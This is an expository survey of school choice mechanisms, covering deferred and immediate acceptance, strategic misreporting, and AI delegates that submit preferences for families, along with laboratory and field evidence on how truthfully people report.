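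A different argument concerns how strongly applicants want a school, which a ranking does not express. Suppose three schools, A, B and C, have one seat each, and three applicants all rank them in that order. The applicants have equal priority at every school, and a lottery breaks ties. Two applicants value the schools at 10, 2 and 0, while the third values them at 10, 8 and 0. Under DA they submit identical lists and each has a one-third chance of each school, so their expected values are 4, 4 and 6.

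Under immediate acceptance, the third applicant can rank B first and be sure of getting it. The other two then each have an even chance of getting A or C. The expected values rise to 5, 5 and 8, and no applicant could do better with another list. One of the first two could be sincere, since her true ranking is also her best report.

*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) credits Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011) with the general result of this kind. The result assumes that all students rank the schools in the same order and that no school gives any student priority. The 2020 paper adds that Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, found the comparison sensitive to the no-priority assumption.

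Babaioff and colleagues then ask who gains when priorities are *coarse*, meaning that schools sort applicants into a few broad classes and a lottery decides within each class. Pathak and Sönmez had assumed a strict order, but many districts have only coarse priorities. In the simplest case, where everyone is in a single class, applicants can benefit from being sincere.

Suppose two applicants each value school A at 10, school D at 6 and no school at 0. School A has one seat. School D has nine, and nine other applicants always rank it first. If our two applicants both rank A first, each has an even chance of getting it and the loser finds D full, so each has an expected value of 5. An applicant who ranks D first while the other ranks A first has a 90% chance of a seat at D, for an expected value of 5.4. If one of them is known to be sincere, the other will choose D, and the sincere one is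 certain to get A. Two sophisticated applicants might each hope that the other will choose D.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large random markets of this kind, neither the share of students who would strictly prefer to be sincere nor the share who would prefer to be sophisticated shrinks to zero as the market grows. Both groups include many students who do better under immediate acceptance and many who do better under DA. This may explain why field estimates disagree. Babaioff and colleagues cite one from Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which both groups gained from immediate acceptance, and one from Amsterdam, in which students did better under DA.

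The advantage of sincerity comes entirely from what rivals expect. If their expectations are fixed, an applicant can only gain from being sophisticated. Babaioff and colleagues therefore interpret the result as applying to groups that others can recognize, such as the residents of a neighbourhood. The users of a delegate with a published policy of truthful reporting could form such a group if other applicants knew who they were.

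### Reasoning a few steps ahead

An equilibrium requires every sophisticated applicant to predict the others' reports correctly. *Level-k* models do not require this. A level-0 applicant is sincere, and a level-$k$ applicant plays a best response to the belief that everyone else is at level $k-1$. Applicants at level 1 and above are semi-sophisticated because they know the rules but oversimplify how other applicants behave.

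Zhang (2017), in *Essays on Matching Theory*, applied this model to immediate acceptance. It assumes that applicants know one another's preferences and priorities, and that anyone above level 0 puts first the best school she thinks she can get. Ana, Ben and Cy would then rank these schools first:

| Level | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | B |
| 1 | A | B | B |
| 2 and above | A | B | C |

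At level 1, Ben expects Ana to take A and sees that he can beat Cy at B. At level 2, Cy expects to lose B to Ben, so he settles for C. The three rows are also the three rounds of DA in this market. Zhang proves that, in general, reasoning to a higher level amounts to running more rounds of DA in one's head. If everyone reasons far enough, immediate acceptance produces the DA matching.

Applicants can also reach these outcomes through experience. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi 2024) models students who choose their reports each year based on the previous year's admission cutoffs. If everyone is truthful in the first year, the outcome reaches the DA matching after finitely many years. If some students remain sincere, the outcome instead settles on a matching in which they have lost their priority to sophisticated students, as in Pathak and Sönmez's theorem.

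A higher level can make an applicant worse off. Suppose that Ana and Ben are sincere and Cy is at level 2. Cy expects Ben to rank B first, so he ranks C first and gets it. But Ben ranks A first, is rejected, and finds B still free in the second round. Cy overestimated Ben and lost B, his own first choice, which he would have got by reporting truthfully. *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (He, 2012) found that parents made this kind of error by playing "safe" too often.

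Zhang also considers applicants who know the true level of everyone below them. In that case, Cy would know that Ben was sincere and would rank B first. To compare the two versions, Zhang simulated markets of 1,000 students and 20 schools, with levels averaging 2 and about 14% of students at level 0. The table gives the average rank of the school that students received in markets with moderately correlated preferences. Lower numbers are better.

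| Student's level | Immediate acceptance, everyone else assumed one level lower | The same, with random lists below the first choice | Immediate acceptance, lower levels known | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

In the second and fourth columns, strategic students keep their true order below the first choice. In the third, they choose their first school carefully and fill in the rest at random, and level-1 students then do worse than sincere students. In every version, immediate acceptance still leaves more students better off than worse off compared with DA. In the second column's version, 33% of students do better than under DA and 13% do worse, but sincere students do worse on average.

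*Level-k reasoning in school choice* (Zhang, 2021), the published version of this work, shows in a more general framework that immediate acceptance is no less efficient than DA. By contrast, Ergin and Sönmez had earlier proved that when all applicants are fully sophisticated and priorities are strict, no equilibrium of immediate acceptance gives any applicant a better school than DA would.

Under DA, level-k models predict truthful reports at every level, because a true report is a best response to any belief about the other applicants. It may not be the only best response, though. If Ben is convinced that he cannot get into A, he expects the same result whether or not he lists it. The prediction therefore assumes that applicants report truthfully when they think it makes no difference. It also assumes that they know the rules, so the models do not cover an applicant who treats DA as if it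 were immediate acceptance.

### Tricks that a limited reasoner can find

Some profitable misreports are much easier to spot than others. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, propose a test for this that compares best cases with best cases and worst cases with worst cases. Let $u_i$ be the value that applicant $i$ places on each school. A misreport $\hat{\succ}_i$ that can be profitable is an *obvious manipulation* if its worst case is better than the worst case of the truth,

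$$\min_{\hat{\succ}_{-i}} u_i\big(\varphi(\hat{\succ}_i,\hat{\succ}_{-i})(i)\big) > \min_{\hat{\succ}_{-i}} u_i\big(\varphi(\succ_i,\hat{\succ}_{-i})(i)\big),$$

or if the same inequality holds with the maximum on both sides. To find such a trick, an applicant needs to know only the best and worst that each report could bring. She does not have to think through what each possible set of rival reports would lead to.

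Ben has an obvious manipulation under immediate acceptance. If he reports truthfully, his worst possible outcome is C. If he ranks B first, his worst possible outcome is B, because nobody has higher priority there. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) illustrates the same point with a student who guarantees herself her second choice by misreporting. The guarantee requires high enough priority at that school. Cy, who has the second-highest priority at B, could not be sure of its only seat.

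*(Non-)Obvious Manipulability of Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms* (2022) lists school-proposing DA and EADA among the mechanisms that participants can manipulate, but not obviously. For example, an applicant who lists only her favourite school under school-proposing DA does no better in the best case than with her full list, which could also get her that school. In the worst case, she gets no place.

*Obvious Manipulations in Matching with and without Contracts* (Arribillaga and Pepa Risma, 2023) generalizes this to hospitals and doctors. A mechanism has no obvious manipulations for doctors if it always gives a stable matching, or one that doctors like at least as much as some stable matching. The result fails when doctors and hospitals must also agree on contract terms, though doctor-proposing DA still has no obvious manipulations for doctors.

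People also use rules of thumb without checking whether they apply. *Sophisticated Students in Boston Mechanism and Gale-Shapley Algorithm for School Choice Problem* (Paudel, 2021) simulates 2,000 students, some of whom move the most popular school from first to second place in their rankings. More of these students benefited under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance, however many made the swap. Because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, a student's own swap cannot have helped her under that mechanism when the other reports and the lottery are held fixed.

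Troyan and Morrill's test describes a participant who cannot reason case by case about what others might do. A delegate that can run a mechanism on thousands of simulated markets does not have this limitation, so its main obstacle to manipulating EADA or school-proposing DA would be a lack of information about the other reports.

### Harmless and harmful mistakes under deferred acceptance

Under DA, applicants cannot get a better match by misreporting their preferences, but they may try anyway. Economists call any such misreport a mistake, even if it does not worsen the applicant's match.

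Suppose first that Ben leaves A off his list because he knows that Ana will take it. He reports B, then C. Ana applies to A, and Ben and Cy apply to B, which keeps Ben. Cy moves to C. Because Ben only skipped an application that would have failed, everyone gets the same school as with true reports, and the matching is stable.

Suppose Ben reports truthfully, but Ana reports B, C, A because she has heard that A is popular. Ana and Cy apply to B, and Ben applies to A. B rejects Ana because Cy outranks her there. She then applies to C, which has no other applicants, and the procedure ends with Ana at C, Ben at A and Cy at B. Ana has fallen from her first choice to her last. She and A form a blocking pair, because she prefers A to C and has the highest priority at A. Her reasoning was wrong because, with that priority, A's popularity could not hurt her.

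Average rank, a common measure of success, would not show the damage. It is five-thirds in both matchings, because Ben and Cy each move up one place while Ana moves down two.

Whether a mistake does harm also depends on the other reports. If both applicants make their mistakes at the same time, Ana, Ben and Cy all apply to B, which keeps Ben. Ana and Cy then apply to C, which keeps Cy. Ana then applies to A, the last school on her list, which is empty.

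| Ana's report | Ben's report | Ana, Ben and Cy receive | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | A, B, C (true) | A, B, C | Yes |
| A, B, C (true) | B, C | A, B, C | Yes |
| B, C, A | A, B, C (true) | C, A, B | No |
| B, C, A | B, C | A, B, C | Yes |

In the last row, Ben's omission of A protects Ana from the effects of her own mistake, but it now harms Ben, who would have got A if he had listed it. The matching is still stable, so a mistake can harm the participant who makes it without creating a blocking pair.

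A mistake can make a matching unstable even when it doesn't hurt the person who makes it. In the variant where Ana prefers B to A, Cy's false report left him no worse off but created a blocking pair. He could submit the same report by mistake because he expected B to reject him.

These results assume that applicants know their own preferences. Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, study students whose preferences depend partly on what other students know about the schools. In this setting, DA is not strategy-proof in general, its outcome may be unstable, and it may leave less informed students worse off. Kloosterman and Troyan call the cause a "curse of acceptance" and show that suitably designed priorities can restore simple strategies and stability. Strategy-proofness in the usual sense removes the advantage of tactical skill, but students who know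 more about the schools still have an advantage.

### When the matching stays nearly stable

In *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, Artemov, Che and He (2023) study DA in large markets where applicants make many mistakes but few that harm them much. Their motivation was field data in which most of the mistakes researchers could identify did not change the applicant's own assignment.

The analysis uses *cutoffs*, where a college's cutoff is the lowest score among the applicants it admits, or zero if it has seats left. A college is *feasible* for an applicant if her score reaches its cutoff. A matching is stable when every applicant is matched to her favourite feasible college.

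Many lists can get an applicant into her favorite feasible college. Suppose her true ranking of four colleges is 1, 2, 3, 4 and all but the first are feasible. Of the 65 lists she could submit, counting the empty one, 21 get her into college 2 if the cutoffs stay fixed. One of them is 2, 4, 3, 1, which puts four of the six pairs of colleges in the wrong order.

In place of exact best responses, Artemov and colleagues require only a *robust equilibrium*. For any small amount $\varepsilon$, once the market is large enough, every applicant must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected result that any report could give her. They prove two main results:

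- A robust equilibrium can exist in which almost all applicants almost always misreport.
- Under the conditions below, the share of applicants who get their favourite feasible college approaches one in every robust equilibrium as the market grows. The share who get the same college as they would if everyone were truthful also approaches one.

The second result does not follow from the definition alone, because very small losses for everyone could in principle add up to an unstable matching. The proof also has to show that one applicant's report barely moves the cutoffs, which market size alone does not guarantee.

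The problem arises in a larger version of the variant market in which Cy is the odd one out. This version has $k$ copies of each applicant and $k$ seats at each school, and every copy of Cy lists only C. The copies of Ana fill B and the copies of Ben fill A. If one Cy reports truthfully, he displaces an Ana at B, who displaces a Ben at A, who displaces another Ana at B. The chain continues until every Ana and every Ben has moved, and the last Ben pushes Cy out of B. Cy gains nothing, so listing only C was a best response, yet the original matching had many blocking pairs. Artemov and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that this can happen in a market of any size.

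They rule it out with conditions on the market and on behaviour:

- The number of colleges stays fixed while applicants and seats grow in proportion.
- Applicants know their own scores, and their lists can include every college.
- Preferences and scores are drawn independently for each applicant, and every combination is possible. A single exam score used by all the colleges is also allowed.
- Every kind of applicant reports truthfully with at least some small probability.

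The model leaves out markets where a lottery sets the priorities, as in New York City's schools, and does not apply to immediate acceptance. The theorem also describes a limit, so it does not establish how large a market has to be.

A delegate fits these conditions well if it drops colleges by comparing its user's exam score with reliable forecasts of the cutoffs. Most of the colleges it drops will be out of reach, and its mistakes will do little harm on average. If the user's priority depends on a lottery that has not yet been drawn, the delegate cannot know which schools are out of reach, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

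A delegate that makes Ana's mistake does not fit at all. A rule such as "avoid popular schools" ignores priority, so it can cause large losses as easily as small ones. Ana's loss would be just as great in a market of a million applicants, because she gives up a seat she was certain to get.

The condition on truthfulness could hold as long as enough families of every kind submitted true rankings, with or without a delegate. It would fail if everyone like Cy used a product that always left B off their rankings. The theorem allows many applicants to follow the same policy, but it does not cover a random fault that corrupts all their reports at once.

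A delegate that learns from a family's old list as if it were the true ranking could also keep leaving out a school that has since become available. Artemov and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a reform that brought new colleges within some students' reach. Predictions that assumed students would submit the same lists as before got 40% of the assignments wrong, while predictions based on preferences inferred from the stability of the earlier matching got 4.5% wrong.

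Errors about what the user wants are the hardest to fit into the theorem. If Ben's delegate submits A, C, B because it misunderstood him, the list is a perfect report of the preferences the delegate inferred. If every delegate in a large market did this, the theorem would imply near-stability for the inferred preferences, but not for the users' true ones. Applicants who write their own lists have a reason to be more careful when more is at stake, but a delegate that has misunderstood its user cannot detect that the mistake is serious.

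## Theory: reporting through a delegate

A user who has a delegate submit her preferences must still decide what to tell the delegate. She could describe her preferences honestly or exaggerate to steer the delegate toward a report that gets her a better school. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, no report serves her better than a truthful one, but which statement to the delegate serves her best depends on how the delegate turns statements into reports.

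### The combined mechanism

Let $m_i$ be what user $i$ tells her delegate, which may be a ranking, a set of scores or a few sentences. The delegate is a function $d_i$ that turns this statement into a report, $\hat{\succ}_i = d_i(m_i)$. The users therefore face the original mechanism combined with all the delegates:

$$(\varphi \circ d)(m) = \varphi\big(d_1(m_1), \dots, d_n(m_n)\big).$$

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) studies when honesty is a user's best policy in combined mechanisms of this kind.

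Suppose that $\varphi$ is strategy-proof and that the delegate submits user $i$'s true ranking whenever she describes it honestly. Write $m_i^*$ for the honest description, so that $d_i(m_i^*) = \succ_i$. Then for any other statement $m_i$,

$$\varphi(d_i(m_i^*), \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i) = \varphi(\succ_i, \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i) \;\succsim_i\; \varphi(d_i(m_i), \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i).$$

The equality holds because the delegate submits the true ranking unchanged. The comparison follows from the mechanism's strategy-proofness, since $d_i(m_i)$ is one of the alternative reports that strategy-proofness covers. Reporting truthfully to the delegate is therefore a dominant strategy.

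This proof works even if the other users' delegates are dishonest or incompetent, but it requires that their reports not depend on what user $i$ tells her own delegate. That condition holds if each delegate sees only its own user's statement, but it can fail if delegates react to one another.

### Delegates that strategize under deferred acceptance

Suppose Ana gives her delegate a score for each school, and her honest scores are 10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The delegate takes 6 points off A because A is popular, then ranks the schools by adjusted score and submits B, C, A. If Ben and Cy report truthfully, DA assigns Ana to C. If she instead gives A a score of 15, its adjusted score is 9, the delegate submits her true ranking, and she gets A. Ana therefore gains by misreporting to her delegate, even though DA is still strategy-proof.

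To do this, she has to know roughly how large the deduction is. A family whose *second* choice is popular would have to raise that school's score enough to undo the deduction without lifting it above their first choice. Ana now needs to understand her delegate instead of DA. That may be harder, because a district can publish the rules of its mechanism, but a delegate built on a language model has no short list of rules to publish.

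A cruder delegate might put A last whatever Ana said. She would then always get C, so she would have no reason to lie, but honesty would not help her either. Dube distinguishes these two faults. A delegate's *regret* is the gap between the result it gets for an honest user and the best result any report could have got her. Its *within-range regret* counts only the reports it would have submitted if she had told it something else. If Ana's scores measure what each school is worth to her, both delegates have a regret of $10 - 5 = 5$. The delegate that deducts points also has a within-range regret of 5, while the cruder one has a within-range regret of 0.

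Dube's main theorem is that the most a user can gain by misleading her delegate equals the delegate's within-range regret. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that users' having no reason to lie to a delegate is not evidence that the delegate serves them well.

The theorem also limits what a provider can do with safety rules. Suppose a rule gives an honest user a worse result than her delegate could otherwise have got her. If she could still get the better result by saying something else, the rule encourages her to exaggerate. To avoid this, the rule must put the better result out of reach whatever she says.

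How a provider applies a restriction can matter as much as the restriction itself. Suppose the form has room for only one school. If Ben's delegate writes out his full ranking and the software then cuts it to fit, only A is submitted, and Ben gets nothing. He would do better to tell the delegate that B is his favourite. If the delegate chooses the best list that the form allows, it submits B, and Ben can be honest about his preferences. Dube proves the general version of this difference between delegates that optimize within a limit and delegates whose lists are cut afterwards.

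Dube tested the idea on 25 language models, each bidding for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The best bid was half of what the item was worth to the client, and seventeen models bid this way at every value tested. Without telling the models, Dube then applied a cap that cut the part of each bid above 40 to two-fifths. Clients of all 25 models could now gain by overstating the item's value. For clients of the seventeen, the best value to report averaged 1.76 times the true value and gained them 5.79 units, about 15% of what an uncapped optimal bid would earn.

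Once a model bids half the stated value, the client's incentive to lie follows arithmetically from the cap. The models' behavior when they could take a limit into account is more informative. When five of them chose from a menu of allowed bids, four picked the best one, leaving their clients no reason to lie. When Dube instead gave the same five the formula for the cap, only two adjusted their bids correctly or nearly so. The other three overcorrected, giving their clients more to gain from lying than before.

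### Best-responding delegates under immediate acceptance

A delegate that passes on the true ranking is a poor choice under immediate acceptance. If Ben tells it his true ranking of A, B, C, he gets only C. He would do better to tell it that B is his favourite.

Now give Ben a delegate that knows the rules and the other two reports, and submits whatever serves his stated preferences best. Ana ranks A first and has priority there, so A is out of reach. The delegate ranks B first, and Ben gets it. He has no reason to mislead this delegate, because for every possible report $r$,

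$$\varphi(d_i(m_i^*), \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i) \;\succsim_i\; \varphi(r, \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i).$$

Any other statement would only lead the delegate to submit a different $r$. Dube calls such a delegate *loyal* and shows that the argument works for any mechanism, as long as the other delegates' behaviour stays fixed.

A best-responding delegate would put into practice the *revelation principle*, a basic result in mechanism design. Varian (1995) explains the simplest case in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. Suppose that each participant in some mechanism has a dominant strategy, which can depend only on her own preferences. A designer can then build a second mechanism that asks for those preferences and plays the strategy for her. The outcome is the same, and reporting truthfully is now a dominant strategy. More general versions replace the dominant strategy with an equilibrium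 strategy. Economists normally use the principle in proofs, to show that they need only consider mechanisms that ask for preferences directly.

Under immediate acceptance, such a delegate would need to know far more than the user's ranking:

- **How strongly the user prefers one school to another**, since applicants with identical rankings can have different best reports.
- **The rules and the priorities**, including how any lottery works.
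- **What the other applicants will submit**, which depends on their preferences and on how their own delegates strategize.

If the delegate's forecast is wrong, the user again has a reason to lie to it. Suppose Cy's delegate overestimates Ben, as Cy himself did in the earlier example, and settles for C. If Cy had claimed that he would accept only B, the delegate would have had nothing to lose by listing B.

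Even accurate delegates can leave users worse off as a group. If every delegate knows all preferences and priorities and plays a best response, Pathak and Sönmez's theorem implies that immediate acceptance produces a stable matching. But Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, shows how much students can lose from such strategic play in large random markets. When everyone reports truthfully, 63% get their first choice. In *any* equilibrium, that share falls toward zero as the market grows. With 1,000 students, there is an equilibrium in which the average student gets her 145th choice, compared with her 7th under truthful reporting. Each user is right to want a delegate that strategizes for her, but more users would get their first choice if every delegate submitted the true ranking.

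### When the other delegates react

So far, the other reports have stayed fixed while a user decides what to tell her delegate. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a setting where the other reports change. Two users each tell a software agent what an item is worth to them, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. The agents learn to favor bids that would have done well in earlier rounds.

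In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a person who bids directly, bidding her true value is a dominant strategy. But suppose two users bid through agents that learn, and one reports a value of 1 to her agent and the other reports 0.5 to his. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and win every time. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5 instead of settling at 0.5. Because those bids set the price, the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

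A user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this by reporting a value of 1. Her agent then wins almost every auction at a price of about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time. If she reported honestly, her agent would lose to the agent with a value of 0.5.

The trick fails in a *first-price auction*, where the winner pays its own bid. If the winning agent bid well below 0.5, the other agent could win at a profit by bidding slightly more. This pushes the price up to about 0.5, so the user who falsely claimed a value of 1 would lose about 0.1 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that honesty toward the agent is a dominant strategy here, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. Their proof covers two agents from a broad class of learning algorithms and assumes that the pattern of bids settles in the long run.

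Whether honesty is best depends on how the agent bids as well as on the auction format. Dube shows that if the agent bids whatever value its user states, the conclusions reverse, so honesty is best in the second-price auction and costly in the first-price one.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan extend the analysis to other games and find that even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misinforming her agent. In one example, two competing firms each have a production cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ per unit. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only $\tfrac{3}{8}$, the agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less in response, and the first firm's profit rises from $\tfrac{1}{36}$ to $\tfrac{1}{32}$. When both firms mislead their agents and neither can gain by changing its claim, each earns only $\tfrac{1}{50}$.

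Much of this does not carry over to a school match. There are no prices, so Ana cannot get a lower one by exaggerating. A family also usually applies only once per child, so the other delegates don't have a long series of rounds in which to respond to what Ana told hers. If the delegates submit their reports once, without seeing one another's instructions, the earlier proof applies, and telling a faithful delegate the truth is a dominant strategy under DA.

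The losing agent's indifference does carry over to delegates that a provider trains on many past or simulated matches. In the variant market where Ana prefers B, Cy gets C under DA whether his delegate submits B, C, A or C, B, A. Training the delegate only on Cy's results therefore does not favour his true ranking. But the ranking the delegate submits determines whether Ana and Ben get their first choices and whether the matching is stable.

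Reactions can also matter in a single match if one provider computes an equilibrium for all its users. Take the earlier two-by-two market, with schools in place of hospitals. Applicant 1 prefers A and applicant 2 prefers B, but applicant 1 has priority at B and applicant 2 has priority at A. Under immediate acceptance, the provider might choose the equilibrium in which applicant 1's delegate ranks B first and applicant 2's ranks A first. Both users get their second choice, and neither delegate could get its user a better school by changing only its own report.

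If applicant 1 had told her delegate that she would accept only A, this would no longer be an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium outcome would give both users their first choice. She would have gained by misleading her delegate, even though it was already playing a best response. But if applicant 2's delegate did not change its report, applicant 1 would end up with no school.

Whether honest reporting passes the test here depends on which equilibria one compares. The same question arises in online advertising, where companies give a budget or a target cost per sale to an *autobidder*, a program that bids for advertising space for them. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) proves that advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting these limits in both first-price and second-price auctions. In one example, an advertiser with a budget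 of 20 claims to have only 10. The bidding settles into a different equilibrium, and the advertiser wins three slots instead of the two in its worst equilibrium under honest reporting.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that this test is too strict because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They instead use two tests, one comparing the worst results of honesty and lying and the other comparing the best. For advertisers with a target cost, second-price auctions pass both tests if the autobidders can choose a separate bid for each slot.

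By these standards, applicant 1 has a reason to lie if she expects the worst equilibrium, because she then gets B if she is honest and A if she claims to accept only A. If she expects the best equilibrium, she has no reason to lie, because she gets A either way. In any market where all the delegates know everyone's stated preferences and priorities, no applicant who expects the best equilibrium has a reason to lie, because the best equilibrium of immediate acceptance gives each applicant the school she would get from DA, and DA is strategy-proof.

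### Software as the rational participant

Varian argued in 1995 that mechanism design might suit software better than people. He thought programs with far more computing power than a person might fit game theory's assumption of "hyper-rational" participants, which critics had long complained about. He also warned that a purchasing agent needs its owner's maximum price, and that a seller who discovered that price could charge it. He proposed using mechanisms in which revealing the truth is a dominant strategy, so that the owner has no need to keep the price secret.

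In matching, that answer works only if nobody else can exploit the information. A hospital's delegate can exploit it, because seeing applicants' true lists makes it safer for the delegate to truncate its own list.

Computer scientists have replied that computing power has limits too. *Computational Mechanism Design* describes a tension between giving participants good incentives, keeping the computation manageable and limiting how much they have to communicate. Dube points out that there is no known efficient method for finding an equilibrium in general, even when all payoffs are known. Real delegates will therefore only approximate best responses. Still, if every delegate's reports come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected result, no user can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misleading her own delegate. Because $\varepsilon$ is hard to calculate exactly, a provider would have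 to estimate it from samples and check it again as the underlying model changed.

Families face a more immediate problem in communicating their preferences to the delegate. Twelve schools can be ranked in 479 million ways, and a parent who writes a few sentences leaves the delegate to infer most of the order. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately language models do this, but theory suggests that small errors can matter. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. In the model, when compatibility depends on enough characteristics, a person does better by meeting two potential partners than by letting a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number.

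Hadfield and Koh also question whether developers can know what a delegate is optimizing, since training may give it a goal the developers did not intend. Varian's argument assumes that the software pursues its owner's interests, and more computing power does not make that more likely.

DA requires the least of a delegate in all these respects. If the form has room for every acceptable school, the user can check the delegate's work by reading the list before the delegate submits it. To check a best-responding delegate under immediate acceptance, she would also need to know what everyone else would submit.

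## Laboratory and field studies of people

Evaluating delegates' errors requires a human baseline. To count people's misreports, researchers need to know their true preferences, so laboratory experiments set those preferences through payments. A participant might earn $16 for a place at school B, $13 for A, and so on down to $2 for her last choice. She will never attend any of these schools, so the payments are her only reason to prefer one to another. Any list that does not rank the schools from highest payment to lowest is therefore a misreport.

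*School choice: an experimental study* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) used this method to compare three mechanisms with 432 participants at the University of Michigan. Groups of 36 competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Each participant had priority at one "district" school, knew only her own payments and submitted a single list. In half the groups the payments reflected quality and distance, so most participants wanted the same two schools. In the other half the payments were random.

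| Mechanism | Truthful, similar preferences | Truthful, random preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 43% |
| Immediate acceptance | 14% | 28% |

For DA and TTC, a list is counted as truthful in these figures if it matches the participant's true preferences down to the district school, because the order below a guaranteed place cannot affect the assignment. Requiring the whole list to match would give a lower rate for the same behaviour.

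Under immediate acceptance, three-quarters of the participants with similar preferences moved their district school up in the rankings they submitted. Such misreporting made the mechanism look better than it was. Across both kinds of market, 71% of participants got the school they had listed first, but only 29% got the school they most wanted. Education researchers had been citing the share of students who got their first listed school as evidence that such systems worked.

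### The disagreement over efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

*School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) reports that participants submitted more true lists under EADA than under DA. If people misreported only when they could gain by it, DA should have produced more. The 970 participants played in groups of five, with five schools, for 20 rounds, and could see everyone's preferences and priorities. EADA had the higher rate of true lists in all three markets, including the two where somebody could gain by misreporting under it.

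*Experimental School Choice with Parents* reports no such difference. Its participants were 324 parents from around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for seats at seven schools, and each person submitted one list. Participants earned £55 for a seat at their first choice and £2 for their last, though some of the students earned half those amounts. Both experiments counted people as truthful only if their whole list was true.

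| Experiment | DA | EADA |
|---|---|---|
| Cerrone and colleagues, nobody can gain under EADA | 44% | 62–71% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, first market where somebody can | 55% | 70% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, second market where somebody can | 55% | 64% |
| *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, parents | 26% | 29% |
| *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, students, full payments | 26% | not tested |
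| *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, students, half payments | 18% | not tested |

Students in the same set-up were no more truthful than parents, so the use of parents does not explain the low rates. Practice does not explain the higher rates in the other experiment either, because truth-telling there was highest at the start and fell over the first few rounds. The number of schools probably matters. Five schools can be ranked in 120 ways and seven in 5,040, so people ranking seven have more ways to depart from the true order. But having more schools should lower the rate under both mechanisms, so it does not explain why the gap between them disappeared.

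What participants know about each other could affect the gap. The parents saw, for each school, how many people had priority over them and how many others would earn most there, so they could easily spot a school that looked out of reach. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, found that when participants knew everyone's preferences, TTC produced more truth-telling than DA, the reverse of the 2006 result.

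The two experiments also described EADA differently. Cerrone and colleagues explained a version close to Kesten's original and suggest that people may have reported truthfully because it was too complex for them to see how to manipulate it. The parents read about the simplified version, which would have weakened any such effect, though neither experiment tested this. The option to refuse a priority waiver explains only part of the gap in truth-telling between EADA and DA. Truth-telling under EADA was lowest, at 62%, when the waiver was compulsory, but that was still well above the 44% under DA.

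Chance may also have contributed. With 108 parents per mechanism, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about 12 points. The parents' results are hard to reconcile with the gaps of 18 points or more in the first market, but they don't rule out the nine-point gap in the last one.

Under DA, about 80 of the 108 parents misreported, but only 14 of them got a different school as a result. Those 14 were worse off by more than two places on average. Under EADA, 29 parents hurt themselves by misreporting and none gained, although at least one profitable misreport was possible. Based on true preferences, 14% of participants had justified envy under DA and 29% under EADA.

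### Misreporting in real matches

Researchers cannot assign preferences outside the laboratory, so they have either asked applicants about their lists or looked for lists that hardly anyone could sincerely mean. Alex Rees-Jones surveyed medical students taking part in the American residency match. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer report in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* that 17% of the 579 respondents said their list was not their true preference order. Only 5% gave a strategic reason. The rest cited reasons such as family or location, which may be part of what they wanted, or said they had made a mistake. The survey was voluntary, and its answers do not show whether a true list would have led to a better job.

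Hassidim and colleagues studied the lists applicants submitted to Israel's match for graduate programs in psychology. The match uses a version of DA in which applicants rank funded and unfunded places in the same program separately. Funding carries prestige and no obligations, and the programs never see the lists, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher, or lists only the unfunded one, is almost certainly misreporting. Of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 in which this could be detected, 137 (19.5%) showed it, although the organisers had told applicants in several ways that it was best to submit a true list.

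This method catches only one kind of misreport, so the real rate may be much higher. For example, an applicant who left her favourite program off the list would look truthful. Hassidim and colleagues also compared what applicants admitted in a survey with the lists they had submitted, and found that the survey understated misreporting.

Shorrer and Sóvágó applied the same idea to Hungarian college admissions, where students gave up tuition waivers by misreporting. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2021), in *School Choice and Loss Aversion*, bring together the estimates of what such lists cost:

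- In Hungary, 12–19% of the detected misreports were costly. Those students lost $3,000–$3,500 on average, which works out at $347–$738 per misreport when the harmless ones are included.
- In Israel, 2–8% were costly.
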